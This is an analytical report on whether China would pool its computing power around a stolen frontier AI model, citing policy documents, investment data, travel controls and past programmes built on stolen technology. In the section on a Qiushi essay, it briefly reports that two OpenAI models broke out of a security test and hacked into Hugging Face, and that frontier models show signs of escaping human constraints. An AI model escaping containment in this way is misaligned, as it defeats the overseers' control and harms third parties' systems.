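The private platforms probably matter most for a frontier project. Alibaba invested 86 billion yuan in the year to March 2025, according to BOFIT (2026), a research institute of the Bank of Finland. That is about three and a half times the state investment Reuters found for 2024, although Alibaba's total includes much besides AI. The platforms also have the engineers who know how to run large clusters.

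**Chip purchases** give the state its most direct influence over new compute.

Reuters reported in 2025 that official guidance required new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese-made AI chips. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had also told private companies, including ByteDance and Alibaba, to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. Tencent's investment grew only 3% in 2025 and missed its target. Its president blamed the supply of chips, which the company could not get for a long time.

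These rules affected the supply of chips, but mostly in ways that would hinder a pooling project. Beijing discouraged companies from importing good foreign chips, accepting less compute in the short run to create a market for Huawei and other domestic suppliers. That makes more sense if it expects a long contest than if it expects to need every available chip within a year or two.

Many cities use subsidies, a gentler method, issuing vouchers that cover 30–60% of the cost of renting computing time. American Affairs reports that Beijing's city government repays 40% of the cost for Chinese-made compute and 30% for foreign compute. Vouchers can shift customers towards domestic chips, but they also spread the compute among more users.

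The state also has some influence inside private companies. In 2021 a state-backed investor took a 1% stake and a board seat in a ByteDance subsidiary, and a similar stake in an Alibaba unit followed in 2023. These holdings mainly concern online content. Communist Party rules call for a party branch in any organisation with at least three party members, and company law obliges firms to support the branch's activities. Officials can use a branch to pass on instructions and gather information, but it does not give them control over a company's computing schedule.

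The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 lets the state requisition civilian property, with compensation, once the national legislature's standing committee decides on mobilisation in response to a threat to the country's security. Data centres would presumably qualify. But a formal mobilisation would alert the country whose model China had just stolen, so the state seems likelier to ask a few chief executives privately.

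Those executives know that the state can punish companies that defy it. Regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, in November 2020 and fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan the following April. But while regulators can stop a share sale with one order, running a stolen model on a company's machines would take months of willing work by its engineers.

Local governments have mostly resisted central direction by carrying on as before. In July 2025 Xi Jinping asked whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and electric cars. A year later local governments were still competing. 廉 (2026) reports that Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, had set aside 128 million yuan a year for computing and AI, including 50 million for vouchers, and aimed to become a "world computing valley". *China, long seen as the world’s factory* (Deng, 2026) reports that Beijing's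 city government planned to add 50,000 petaflops in six months. National policy also calls for more computing, so neither city was disobeying an order, but both have their own reasons to keep their chips busy with local customers.

Companies have resisted using domestic chips where these would have slowed them down. DeepSeek went back to training on Nvidia chips after its trouble with Huawei's, and other developers rent Nvidia machines abroad. Officials seem to have tolerated this, perhaps because they want competitive models as well as a domestic chip industry.

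### The prediction for mid-2026

*AI 2027* predicted that China would start pooling compute in mid-2026. The AI Futures Project has marked that prediction as probably wrong, and the evidence up to December 2026 supports that judgement.

The scenario was right that the central government would become much more interested in computing that year. The decision on the six networks came in April, the reported spending plan in June and Gao's roadmap in July. But the companies remained rivals with separate budgets. Tencent's investment nearly tripled in 2026, according to BOFIT, and during the shortage in April each developer had to ration service to its own customers. A working national project would have had first claim on scarce chips, and officials would have had to decide which of these companies' services to cut.

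New construction is spread out too. In late October state television showed building work at hubs across the country, including 26 computing centres in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. It said the region's computing was used for, among other things, a model for trading animal fodder and a system that recognises cows by their faces. But China now also has one cluster of 100,000 domestic chips and 20 clusters of about 10,000, according to 中财网. The 21 clusters would together hold around 300,000 chips, many of them much slower than an H100. The largest could serve as the core of a later project.

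China could still pool its computing power after the missed date. In the scenario, it does so because its leaders come to believe that AI will soon do AI research, and China's real leaders could reach that view quickly. They would then start with a better inventory and more state-run data centres than they had in 2025, but private companies would still hold much of the best hardware.

### What a secret project would leave visible

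All this evidence comes from public sources, and a government planning to use a stolen model would have good reason to hide its project. How much of the project it could hide depends on the project's size.

A single site with most of China's chips would need between 1 and 4 gigawatts of power. The data centre cluster at Gui'an, in Guizhou, is an example of the electrical equipment involved. American Affairs lists five substations and 130 dedicated lines already in place there, with a larger substation under construction to add 4 gigawatts. Satellites can photograph such equipment, as well as the cooling plant and the months of building work. A government could place the site among ordinary data centres, where another substation would attract less notice, but the site would still be large.

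If the state diverted deliveries of several hundred thousand chips, Chinese companies would report missing orders, delay models or cut services. Some of this happened during a shortage in April 2026, but growing demand and limited supply explain that shortage well enough without a secret project, and they affected the whole industry at once.

A smaller project would be much harder to find. At OpenAI's ratio of power to compute, 10,000 H100e need about 11 megawatts, which an ordinary data centre can supply. That much hardware could hold nearly 180 copies of the ten-trillion-weight model described earlier, so a government could study a stolen model and make limited use of it without building anything new. It could also spread a larger project over existing sites, and the only sign might be that some of their capacity was no longer available to other users. Public evidence is much better at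 ruling out a giant new campus than at ruling out a small project or one spread over existing sites.

Speculation about a hidden AI site has included a military complex under construction south-west of Beijing. In January 2025 the Financial Times reported that satellite images showed work on an area of about 1,500 acres, with deep holes that experts thought would hold hardened bunkers. American officials expected the site to become a wartime command centre for China's leaders. The images are good evidence of a very large military building project, but its size and secrecy are what one would expect of a command bunker. The case for an AI project there would need evidence of gigawatts of new power supply, matching cooling equipment or chip deliveries.

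## What Chinese officials and China specialists say about a single national AI project

China's AI companies were still rivals in December 2026, and only a few leaders in Beijing have the authority to make them combine. None of those leaders has publicly proposed doing so. China specialists therefore rely on indirect evidence, mainly policy documents, the actions of officials and companies, and leaks to journalists. Most of this evidence suggests that the state wants very advanced AI and expects several competing companies to build it.

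### What the policy documents ask for

The case that Beijing would pool its compute begins with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at almost any mental task. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, sets out the fullest version. It argues that AGI has moved from a distant research topic to a goal of national planning, and that policy documents since 2017 record the change. The main documents differ widely in rank and purpose.

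| Text | Issued by | Purpose | Bearing on pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Generation AI Development Plan, 2017 | State Council, China's cabinet | National plan for AI | Lists the theory of general AI as a research topic |
| Beijing's AGI measures, May 2023 | City government | Make the city an AI hub | Call for pooling compute across several clouds |
| Remarks to the Politburo, April 2025 | Xi Jinping | Set the direction for all officials | Call for companies to lead innovation |
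| "AI+" opinions, August 2025 | State Council | Spread AI through the economy and government | Set milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035 |

The only explicit call to pool compute comes from a city government, which ranks lowest among these sources and has no authority over chips in other provinces. Xi's remarks, the most authoritative, instead call for companies to lead a system that also includes universities, research institutes and users.

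The Jamestown Foundation places these texts within the "new national system". This is an updated version of what Chinese officials call the whole-nation system, in which the state directs ministries, institutes and companies towards one national goal. Under the new system, the state builds computing centres, pays for research and sets standards, while firms such as Alibaba and ByteDance stay intact and turn breakthroughs into products. Jamestown expects new national AI programmes in the medium term, but it does not predict that Beijing will merge the country's AI developers. It also rejects the word "moonshot" for what China is doing.

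Parts of the argument rest on inference. Xi's 2018 speech on AI never used the term AGI, but Jamestown concludes that it "presupposed AGI ambitions". In 2023 the Politburo called for developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI or just general-purpose AI. ChinaTalk points out that an article in the Party newspaper People's Daily a couple of months later explained the term by contrasting it with specialised AI, which suggests the less ambitious meaning.

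For *China's Cognitive AI Research* (2023), Hannas, Chang and colleagues at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, had experts assess Chinese scientific publications, and concluded that China's public claim to be working towards AGI was genuine. But the state-backed work covers many approaches. Shanghai's 2025 programme, for example, lists robots that learn from the physical world, groups of cooperating machines and systems modelled on the brain. If the government pooled its chips around a stolen language model, it would have to favour that approach over the others, each of which has its own institutes and backers.

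### The case against a single push

In early 2025, ChinaTalk published a debate written by an anonymous author between two fictional characters, a "Believer", who thinks China is racing to build AGI, and a "Skeptic". Both cite speeches, budgets and company statements.

The Believer's best evidence is how quickly officials embraced DeepSeek. Within weeks of the company's breakthrough, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had met Premier Li Qiang and Xi. Gao Wen, who once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in People's Daily that AI was the "strategic commanding height in great power competition". The Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) of support for AI over five years, at an event attended by the main economic ministries and the largest technology companies.

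The Skeptic points out that the Bank of China's funds were also for robotics, new materials and biomanufacturing, and that an earlier state "megaproject" on AI spent about $300 million on dozens of small research projects. When the industry ministry named AGI in a funding round, it asked for data centres with 1,024 chips and listed AGI alongside the metaverse. The Skeptic also notes that China added perhaps a million AI chips in 2024, yet nobody gathered 100,000 of them in one place, and attributes this to a lack of belief in AGI. The Believer blames export controls instead. China now has one cluster of 100,000 domestic chips, so this part of the debate is dated.

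The author sides with the Skeptic, especially on the government, and finds no "whole nation" effort to centralise resources. A reader who had taken part in unofficial diplomatic talks on AI agreed, saying they had met more sceptics than believers. The comment is anecdotal, but it is one of the few claims on this question based on conversations with people close to policy. The author says the sign of a change would be the government or major investors "radically centralizing resources" while altering their public tone. By late 2026 state spending plans had grown and the tone had shifted somewhat, but the companies had not combined.

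Li Yan, who directs a technology security institute at the state-linked China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, argues in *America's Genesis Mission* (Li, 2025) that a single project would be a mistake. Li was criticising an American plan to combine government laboratories' data and computing power for scientific research, which the White House had compared to the Manhattan Project. Li writes that the atomic bomb was a single goal that could be reached by concentrating effort on specific physics and engineering problems, whereas AI advances through constant changes to data, algorithms and computing power. Li also argues that nobody knows which path will work, and that AI's value comes from its use across society. Government agencies, universities and technology companies are also hard to coordinate, according to Li, because each wants to protect its own data and intellectual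 property.

Li was writing for foreign readers about a rival's programme, so the article may not reflect the advice that officials receive in private. Its reasoning would still apply to China, whose companies also have secrets to protect. The argument from uncertainty is weaker against a project built on a stolen model, because a thief with a working frontier model already knows one approach that works and can concentrate on it, at least for the first successor.

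Other specialists describe a system built on rivalry. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American champions with a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese developers. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) calls the competition among these developers brutal, and *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) calls the state's approach "managed pluralism". These accounts explain why officials might hesitate to pick one company. If new leaders keep emerging, the company picked in January may be the wrong one by December. A stolen model would reduce this risk because the chosen company would no longer need to have the best model of its own.

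### A warning in the Party's theory journal

China's leaders would have a much stronger reason to pool compute if they thought AI was about to start improving itself rapidly. That idea appeared in November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, in an essay on the challenges of governing AI internationally, signed Qing Yuan (2026). *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop unintended goals and even threaten human survival.

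According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy, called the warning in a *Qiushi* essay the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. *Qiushi* explains and promotes the Party's thinking, but its essays are not instructions to ministries. Some readers may take the warning as the journal's own view. The Chinese phrase for "intelligence explosion" can also mean, more loosely, a "burst" of intelligence, which does not imply that AI repeatedly improves itself.

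Qing Yuan recommends shared tools for detecting risks, early-warning systems, computing support for poorer countries, and international cooperation that starts with less sensitive subjects such as disaster relief. The essay also criticises export controls and exclusive clubs of countries. It does not propose a national project or a slowdown. The omission of a national project is only weak evidence that none is planned, because an essay on diplomacy would be an odd place to announce one.

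A July commentary on the journal's website reached a similar conclusion after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a security test and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Zhong Yan, who signed the commentary, wrote that countries should speed up AI governance but by no means stop developing AI, and blamed the incident partly on America's market-led approach.

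Fear of losing control could give officials a reason to keep a stolen model in one guarded place, under one organisation. It could also make them wary of letting thousands of copies of the model run the country's most important research, especially if they could not tell what goals the foreign company's training had given it.

### How Beijing reacted to Claude Mythos

Beijing's response to Claude Mythos showed how it reacts to a sudden American advance. Anthropic revealed the model in April 2026 and at first limited it to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* cites a July Reuters report that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to China's best models. That month Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI must always remain under human control, but he also praised openness. Moonshot then released its powerful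 Kimi K3 model openly, apparently without close official scrutiny.

These reactions concern who may use a model, and none of them moved chips or merged companies. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* suggests that Mythos also alarmed American officials enough to open talks with China on AI safeguards. In November, the day after meeting Xi, Donald Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails". As jacquesthibs notes, China's own record of the meeting adds little detail.

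Mythos was an American model that Beijing did not possess, so ChinaTalk also considered what would happen if a Chinese company built an equivalent. In the first of its three scenarios, the company, Z.ai, releases the model openly. In the second, ministries and trusted companies get it first and the public gets a weakened version later. In the third, the state keeps the full model for itself, gives Z.ai a lucrative contract and "persuades" other developers to sign over much of their compute in China and South-East Asia.

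The third scenario is the closest any of these specialists comes to forecasting pooling. Four ChinaTalk writers put its chances at 10%, 15%, 20% and 45%. The compute transfer is only one detail of the scenario, so their odds for pooling alone would presumably be lower. The odds are personal judgements and apply only if a Chinese company builds such a model.

Jordan Schneider, who put the chance of a single national project at 15%, thinks Xi learned from his crackdown on technology companies that he cannot rely on the state for the breakthroughs needed to keep up with the frontier. Irene Zhang, who put it at 45%, thinks it would be out of character for Chinese regulators to let a dangerous model spread and deal with the consequences later. She also points to China's long history of secret strategic projects, and thinks a model would be easier to hide than the mines and factories of the past.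 Another of the writers warned that everyone with enough technical knowledge to brief China's leaders also has a stake in the AI industry. A company chief is likely to favour a national project if it would be built around their own company, and to oppose it otherwise.

### What a stolen model or an American project might change

None of the four writers estimated what Beijing would do with a stolen model. Having one would answer the Skeptic's main objection, because leaders who doubted AGI could watch the model do research. It would also create a new need for secrecy, so officials could hardly give the model to dozens of competing companies whose engineers change jobs and publish their work.

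Secrecy does not require pooling compute, however. A cautious government could give the model to one trusted team with a small cluster of chips and leave every other company alone. It would have reason to take the others' chips only if it expected more compute to speed up progress greatly. That belief is becoming more common among Chinese developers. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls AI that improves itself "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs. But jacquesthibs's impression is that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but don't yet expect AI far beyond human ability. Leaders who shared that view would see less reason to disrupt the rest of the industry for a lead of a few months.

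An American national project might be a more persuasive reason to pool compute, because Chinese officials could present pooling as a response. Beijing did not combine China's developers in response to the Genesis Mission, the plan Li criticised. That has been a weak test, though, because the American plan also left OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as competitors.

### Researchers as a scarce resource

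Beijing has been quicker to restrict researchers than to take control of companies' chips. In March 2025 officials reportedly advised AI executives not to visit the United States (The Decoder, *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving*). Travel controls began at DeepSeek in early 2026. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that companies were asking top researchers to hand in their passports. In April the government ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company founded in China, and stopped Manus's co-founders from leaving the country (Nusca, 2026, *China restricts travel for top AI talent*).

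In May, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba, now needed official approval to travel abroad (*China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms*, Bloomberg Law, 2026). Officials decide who needs approval by the importance of their work, not by seniority alone, according to Information Age. By late September, some spouses and children also needed approval, according to *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한* (정, 2026), which also cites Bloomberg.

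The published law is narrower than the restrictions described in these reports. Under a regulation in force since 15 September, ministries can bar citizens from leaving China for breaking rules such as export controls in ways that may endanger industrial or technological security. Song and Guan, two lawyers who analysed the regulation, conclude that a person's job or employer is not sufficient grounds for a ban. If Bloomberg's sources are right that officials are restricting people because of their jobs, the travel approvals must rest on some other authority or on informal pressure.

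These measures keep researchers in China, and a national project could use the lists behind them to identify recruits. But the measures do not make researchers work together, and they may discourage talented people from joining Chinese companies or returning from abroad. Damien Ma, who directs Carnegie China, said that "carrots are more important than sticks" in keeping talent.

State investment brings officials closer to the companies but has so far given them little control. In May, Fortune (2026) described the state's main semiconductor fund as the lead investor in DeepSeek's first outside funding round. But when the round closed in June, Liang was reported to have put in 20 billion yuan and Tencent 10 billion, while the national AI fund contributed 1 billion, less than 2% of a total above 50 billion (TMTPost, *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round*, 2026).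 The national AI fund was the only investor exempt from terms that denied the others voting rights, according to a report cited in Emirates 24|7's *China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure*.

State funds and the state carrier China Mobile have also bought into Moonshot, a rival of DeepSeek. *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups* (Cheng, 2026), a China Daily article, describes this as the "national team" consolidating around a few champions. A researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences told China Daily that such investors bring access to computing power as well as money. If so, the state could gradually steer more compute towards a few companies. But it is backing companies that compete with each other, and the venture arm of Meituan, a private food delivery company, led Moonshot's latest funding round.

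A closed project would need some of these companies' best people, particularly at the start. Automated researchers could do much of the work later, but engineers would first have to get the stolen model running on Chinese chips, and those with the most relevant experience work at companies such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. ChinaTalk observes that China has a limited number of star AI researchers, that they form a close circle, and that many have lived abroad. Security officials may distrust them for that reason, yet have nobody else to ask. Zhang therefore imagined the state absorbing part of an existing company instead of building a secret laboratory from nothing.

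Moving people also costs output, and the earlier condition for moving chips applies to them too. If a researcher becomes g times as productive at the closed site but loses D months to vetting, relocation and learning new systems, the move pays in a race of T months only if

D < T × (1 − 1/g)

In a one-year race, a researcher who becomes 25% more productive after moving must be working again within 2.4 months to make up for the lost time. If access to the stolen model doubles their productivity, the limit is six months. This calculation leaves out the harm to their old team, which may lose the only person who understood its training software. Researchers at the closed site could still read what other Chinese companies published but would share nothing in return, and if the site took enough of those companies' staff, the companies would publish less.

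### Plans that would not appear in print

The travel controls show that Chinese practice can change well before published policy does. Officials were restricting travel by staff at private companies months before the new exit regulation took effect, and outsiders learned of this only from leaks. A plan to steal a foreign model would be kept much more secret. The people who write China's public AI strategy might know nothing about it, so even if they write sincerely, their documents could be a poor guide to what would happen after a theft. Interviews are limited in the same way, since anyone who knew of such a plan would have strong reasons not to discuss it.

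The documents can also overstate what the government is doing. Local governments and ministries announced AGI programmes in 2023 that led mostly to competitions, subsidies and small clusters, and a foreign reader who took the titles literally would have expected far more. Conduct is harder to fake, so it would be better evidence of a national project than any speech if several leading developers stopped releasing open models at about the same time, well-known researchers dropped out of public view, and companies signed their rented compute over to a rival.

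## Past state programmes built on stolen technology

Some past secret state programmes built on foreign technology are documented in archives and court records. The Soviet atomic bomb project is the closest precedent for stealing a design and then pooling a country's resources around it. Two Chinese memory-chip companies, Fujian Jinhua and CXMT, are more recent cases with opposite outcomes. China's ongoing effort to reproduce the world's most advanced chipmaking machines is the best guide to how its present government organises such work.

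### The Soviet atomic bomb

The first important secret to reach Moscow, in October 1941, was a British report concluding that 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would be enough for a bomb. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet project, says in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018) that the Soviet government did nothing with the report because the German army was advancing on Moscow and because Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, thought the information was so good that it might be a trap. Stalin approved a project in September 1942, but Holloway estimates that it still had only about a thousand people, or fewer, in early 1945.

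Soviet physicists already understood the basic idea. Before the German invasion, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton had calculated that a bomb would need 10 kg of fissile material, close to the British figure of about 11 kg. They built on a paper that Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Britain, had published openly. Holloway thinks they could have continued without the spies, though more slowly.

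The most valuable thefts came later, from Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team there, told the Soviets about implosion, in which explosives squeeze the bomb's core until a chain reaction starts. Carnegie Corporation's (1995) summary of Holloway's book calls this key information. Oscar Seborer, an engineer, also passed on details of the design between 1944 and 1946, but historians publicly identified him only decades later, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in US Manhattan Project* (2019). The US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1951) knew of no successful atomic espionage in the country after 1946.

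Stalin made the atomic bomb a top priority only after the United States destroyed Hiroshima. In August 1945 he set up a directorate to manage the new plants and a Special Committee of nine people, two of them scientists. In January 1946 he told Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific leader, to work "on a Russian scale" and spare no expense. By 1951 the project employed over 600,000 people. About half mined or prospected for uranium, over 200,000 worked in construction, and about 100,000 worked in the laboratories and the plants that made bomb material.

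So many people looked for uranium because the Soviet Union had hardly any, and in August 1945 its leaders did not know where they would get enough. A Soviet team in Germany had found 100 tons of uranium oxide, which Kurchatov reportedly said saved a year in building the first reactor. American forces had removed ten times as much from territory that was about to come under Soviet control, and had bombed a German plant that made uranium metal. In December 1945 General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, claimed that the United States controlled about 90% of the world's uranium and thorium. But in 1946 Soviet prospectors found large deposits in eastern Germany, and the Soviet project eventually had all the uranium it needed.

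The first Soviet bomb exploded on 29 August 1949, four years after the Special Committee began work. It was roughly a copy of Fat Man, the American plutonium bomb. According to MiGFlug's *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb*, a post on a company blog, Beria insisted on an exact copy because the American design had already worked, overruling scientists who had a lighter design of their own.

Estimates of the time the spies saved are fairly similar. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites an estimate of six months to two years for Fuchs alone, and the Federation of American Scientists cites estimates of about two years for the spies as a group. If the project would otherwise have taken four and a half to six years, the theft shortened it by between a ninth and a third.

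The estimates depend on guesses about what Soviet scientists would have done unaided, and people have had reasons to slant them. In the 1990s some former intelligence officers said that their information had made the bomb possible. This offended the scientists, who published the secret record of their own work. They agreed that the intelligence had helped them avoid dead ends, but said they still had many questions to solve themselves. One rough check is the CIA's estimate, made as early as 1946, that the Soviet Union might have a bomb between 1950 and 1953. The first Soviet bomb came a few months before that range.

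### Fujian Jinhua

Fujian Jinhua was a Chinese state-owned company that planned to make DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. It had a $6 billion factory complex in south-eastern China and a manufacturing deal with United Microelectronics (UMC), a Taiwanese chipmaker. American prosecutors alleged that secrets belonging to Micron, the largest American memory maker, had reached Jinhua through UMC.

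In 2018 the US government indicted Jinhua and barred it from buying American components, software or technology, according to GDN Online's *Chinese firm Fujian Jinhua cleared of US allegations*. The ban stopped Jinhua's plans almost at once, because a memory factory needs American equipment and the engineers who maintain it. Even a perfect copy of Micron's designs would have been of little use without machines to make the chips.

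UMC pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft in 2020, paid $60 million and helped the prosecutors. But in February 2024 a federal judge in San Francisco found the Chinese company, Jinhua, not guilty, as Bloomberg's *Chinese chip maker cleared of spying charges* reports. The judge concluded that prosecutors had not proved that Jinhua misappropriated Micron's data. By then, Jinhua had been on the export blacklist for more than five years.

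### CXMT

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), founded in the Chinese city of Hefei in 2016, is now China's largest DRAM maker. South Korean prosecutors say it reached that position using a manufacturing process that Samsung had spent five years and 1.6 trillion won (over $1 billion) developing.

The case centres on a Process Recipe Plan, a list of roughly 600 steps for making a chip, with the equipment and settings for each. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap to steal Samsung DRAM*, prosecutors describe a plan called Project Hefei with a schedule for the theft. CXMT would obtain Samsung's recipe by September 2016, hire key Samsung engineers by October, finish development in July 2017 and start making 10,000 wafers a month by August 2018. (A wafer is a silicon disc that a factory cuts into chips.) The article's text attributes this account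 to prosecutors, although its headline attributes it to a court.

The courts have so far ruled on individuals. In April 2026 a Seoul court sentenced a former Samsung employee surnamed Jeon to seven years in prison. It ruled that the leaked data was a "national core technology", a legal category in South Korea, according to Reuters' *Former Samsung Electronics researcher jailed for leaking chip technology to Chinese firm* (2026). 채 reports in *100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다* (2026) that the court also found Jeon had used Samsung's technology knowing that it was leaked. A former Samsung manager surnamed Kim received six years on appeal in 2025, but South Korea's Supreme Court sent the case back in February 2026 because the lower court had not ruled separately on acquiring, using and passing on the secrets.

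Jeon denied the charges at first but confessed during the appeal. He testified that CXMT's early recipe was poor and that it improved quickly after another Samsung engineer, surnamed Park, joined. Investigators say Park had copied the process by hand onto 12 pages of a notebook. Jeon said he was "100%" sure that the recipe was Samsung's, because in 2018 CXMT ordered the equipment for a whole production line at once, for 1.5 trillion won. He argued that no company would take that risk without a recipe that was certain to work.

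That argument is an inference from an investment decision, and Jeon has an interest in pleasing the appeal court. Most of the other defendants say they did not know anyone had brought in the recipe illegally. They say engineers worked out the process from their combined experience and memory. Park, who could settle much of the dispute, is in China and the subject of an Interpol notice.

CXMT relied mainly on the people it recruited. Recruiters offered Samsung engineers at least twice their old pay after tax, and some Korean staff joined through a fertiliser company CXMT had set up. Executives used the code name "Yellow Mountain" for Samsung. Jeon also told the court that when CXMT started, it lacked basic laboratory facilities and had no plans to do its own research, according to TechSpot's *Chinese memory firm CXMT relied on leaked Samsung technology* (2026).

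Even so, CXMT did not mass-produce chips with this process until 2023, seven years after the alleged theft. Samsung had taken five years to develop it. No court has estimated how much time the theft saved, which is hard to judge because a company without laboratories might never have developed the process alone. Prosecutors have estimated that the theft cost Samsung 5 trillion won in sales in 2024. According to Reuters, they also say the leak helped China develop high-bandwidth memory, the part Huawei most lacks for its AI chips.

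Jinhua and CXMT were both young Chinese companies in the same industry, and prosecutors connected both to a foreign rival's secrets. Access to machines is the clearest difference between Jinhua, which stalled, and CXMT, which grew. In 2018 the United States cut Jinhua off from equipment, while CXMT was placing its large equipment order. The comparison is imperfect, because Jinhua also depended on a foreign partner that was under indictment, whereas CXMT had hired its expertise directly.

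### China's lithography programme

China's best-known state science programme, "Two Bombs, One Satellite", is a better precedent for pooling than for theft, because the Soviet Union willingly supplied much of the early nuclear technology before it withdrew its experts in 1960. The programme produced an atomic bomb in 1964, a hydrogen bomb in 1967 and a satellite in 1970.

The closest modern parallel is China's attempt to build extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light of a very short wavelength to print the smallest circuits onto silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, and it has never sold one to a customer in China. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype in early 2025. The report relies on unnamed people who know the project.

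Former ASML engineers built the prototype by reverse-engineering the company's machines. Sources told Reuters that this would have been nearly impossible without the engineers' intimate knowledge of the technology. Some of the engineers worked under false names and had identity cards in those names. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components from older machines. A camera films each desk, and the graduates earn bonuses for success. The project also buys used parts through intermediaries that hide the final customer.

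How much of this counts as theft is uncertain. Taking apart a purchased machine differs from copying confidential files, although former ASML staff remain bound by confidentiality agreements. Reuters could not determine whether ASML had taken legal action against anyone in the programme.

The government runs the project, and Huawei coordinates a network of companies and state research institutes with thousands of engineers. An institute in Changchun worked out how to feed the light into the machine's optical system. Huawei isolates its teams so that few employees know the scope of the work, and many employees sleep on site during the week. The project shows that the present Chinese state can get private companies and public institutes to work together on one secret goal for several years.

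The programme to build chipmaking machines is weaker evidence that the state could pool AI chips. Huawei has a strong commercial reason to want better machines, since American export controls limit what it can make. The programme's recruits came mostly from abroad or from universities, so no Chinese competitor had to give up its main business. Pooling AI chips would require Alibaba or ByteDance to give up chips that already earn them money.

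The programme still lacks precise optics. ASML's machines focus their light with mirrors that the German company Zeiss takes months to make, and the Chinese team has struggled to obtain anything comparable. The prototype produces EUV light but had made no working chips when Reuters reported on it. It had still made none by August 2026, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). The government aims to make the first chips in 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic.

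More recent news also shows China behind ASML in lithography. In October 2026 a Shanghai company showed a 15-watt EUV light source, while ASML's commercial machines use sources of several hundred watts. Li (2026) writes in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* that the Shanghai source is three to five years from mass production. China has also begun to produce less advanced lithography machines that use deep-ultraviolet light, but James reports that it makes about five a year, compared with 130 for ASML.

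ASML needed 18 years to get from its first prototype in 2001 to commercial chips in 2019. If China makes working chips by 2028 or 2030, it will have taken three to five years from its own prototype. That would be much faster, but the milestones differ, because making a few working chips is much easier than making chips for sale. The Chinese dates are also targets, and CXMT's alleged schedule is an example of how far such plans can slip.

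### How stolen weights differ from a stolen design

These cases cannot show how often such programmes succeed. Historians study the Soviet bomb because it worked, and the memory-chip cases reached the courts because investigators found evidence. Thefts that produced nothing useful, and successful ones that nobody noticed, would probably have left little trace.

| Programme | What it obtained | What it pooled | What stayed scarce | Time taken | Time the theft saved |
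|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet bomb | Bomb design and research results | Over 600,000 people, with mines and plants | Uranium | 4 years from the Special Committee | Six months to two years |
| Fujian Jinhua | Micron's secrets, not proved in court | A $6 billion state-backed complex | American equipment | Plans stopped in 2018 | None |
| CXMT | Samsung's process, as one trial court found | Money and former Samsung engineers | Experienced engineers | 7 years to mass production | No estimate |
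| EUV machines | Knowledge of former ASML staff, used parts | Companies and institutes, coordinated by Huawei | Precise optics | No chips yet; target 2028–2030 | Unknown |

Each programme obtained knowledge but still needed materials, equipment or skilled people to use it. Stalin could overcome the uranium shortage by sending several hundred thousand people to look for ore, because there was ore to find. AI chips are more like the equipment Jinhua lacked, because the lithography programme is unlikely to supply the machines for making better chips before the end of the decade.

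Stalin also had no private owners to persuade. He could order factories, scientists and prisoners into the project, and a ruined country bore the burden. China's government, by contrast, would need companies' engineers to cooperate.

The largest difference between stealing model weights and these earlier thefts is how soon the thief can use what was stolen. The Soviet Union could not turn Fuchs's information into a weapon until it had built reactors, made plutonium and learned to shape it, and CXMT had to build and tune a factory. A thief with enough suitable chips could skip such work and have a stolen model running within weeks or months, so the theft could save a far larger share of the time than the ninth to a third saved by the Soviet project.

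However, the stolen model would lose its value much faster than the Soviet bomb or CXMT's chip process did. In early 1950, four days after Fuchs confessed in London, President Truman ordered work on the much more powerful hydrogen bomb to continue (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025), but the Soviet bomb could still destroy a city. CXMT's process was seven years old when it reached mass production, and customers still bought the chips. By contrast, if AI algorithms keep improving as fast as they did between 2012 and 2023, a rival could match the stolen model with one sixty-fourth of the original compute after four years, the time the Soviet project took.

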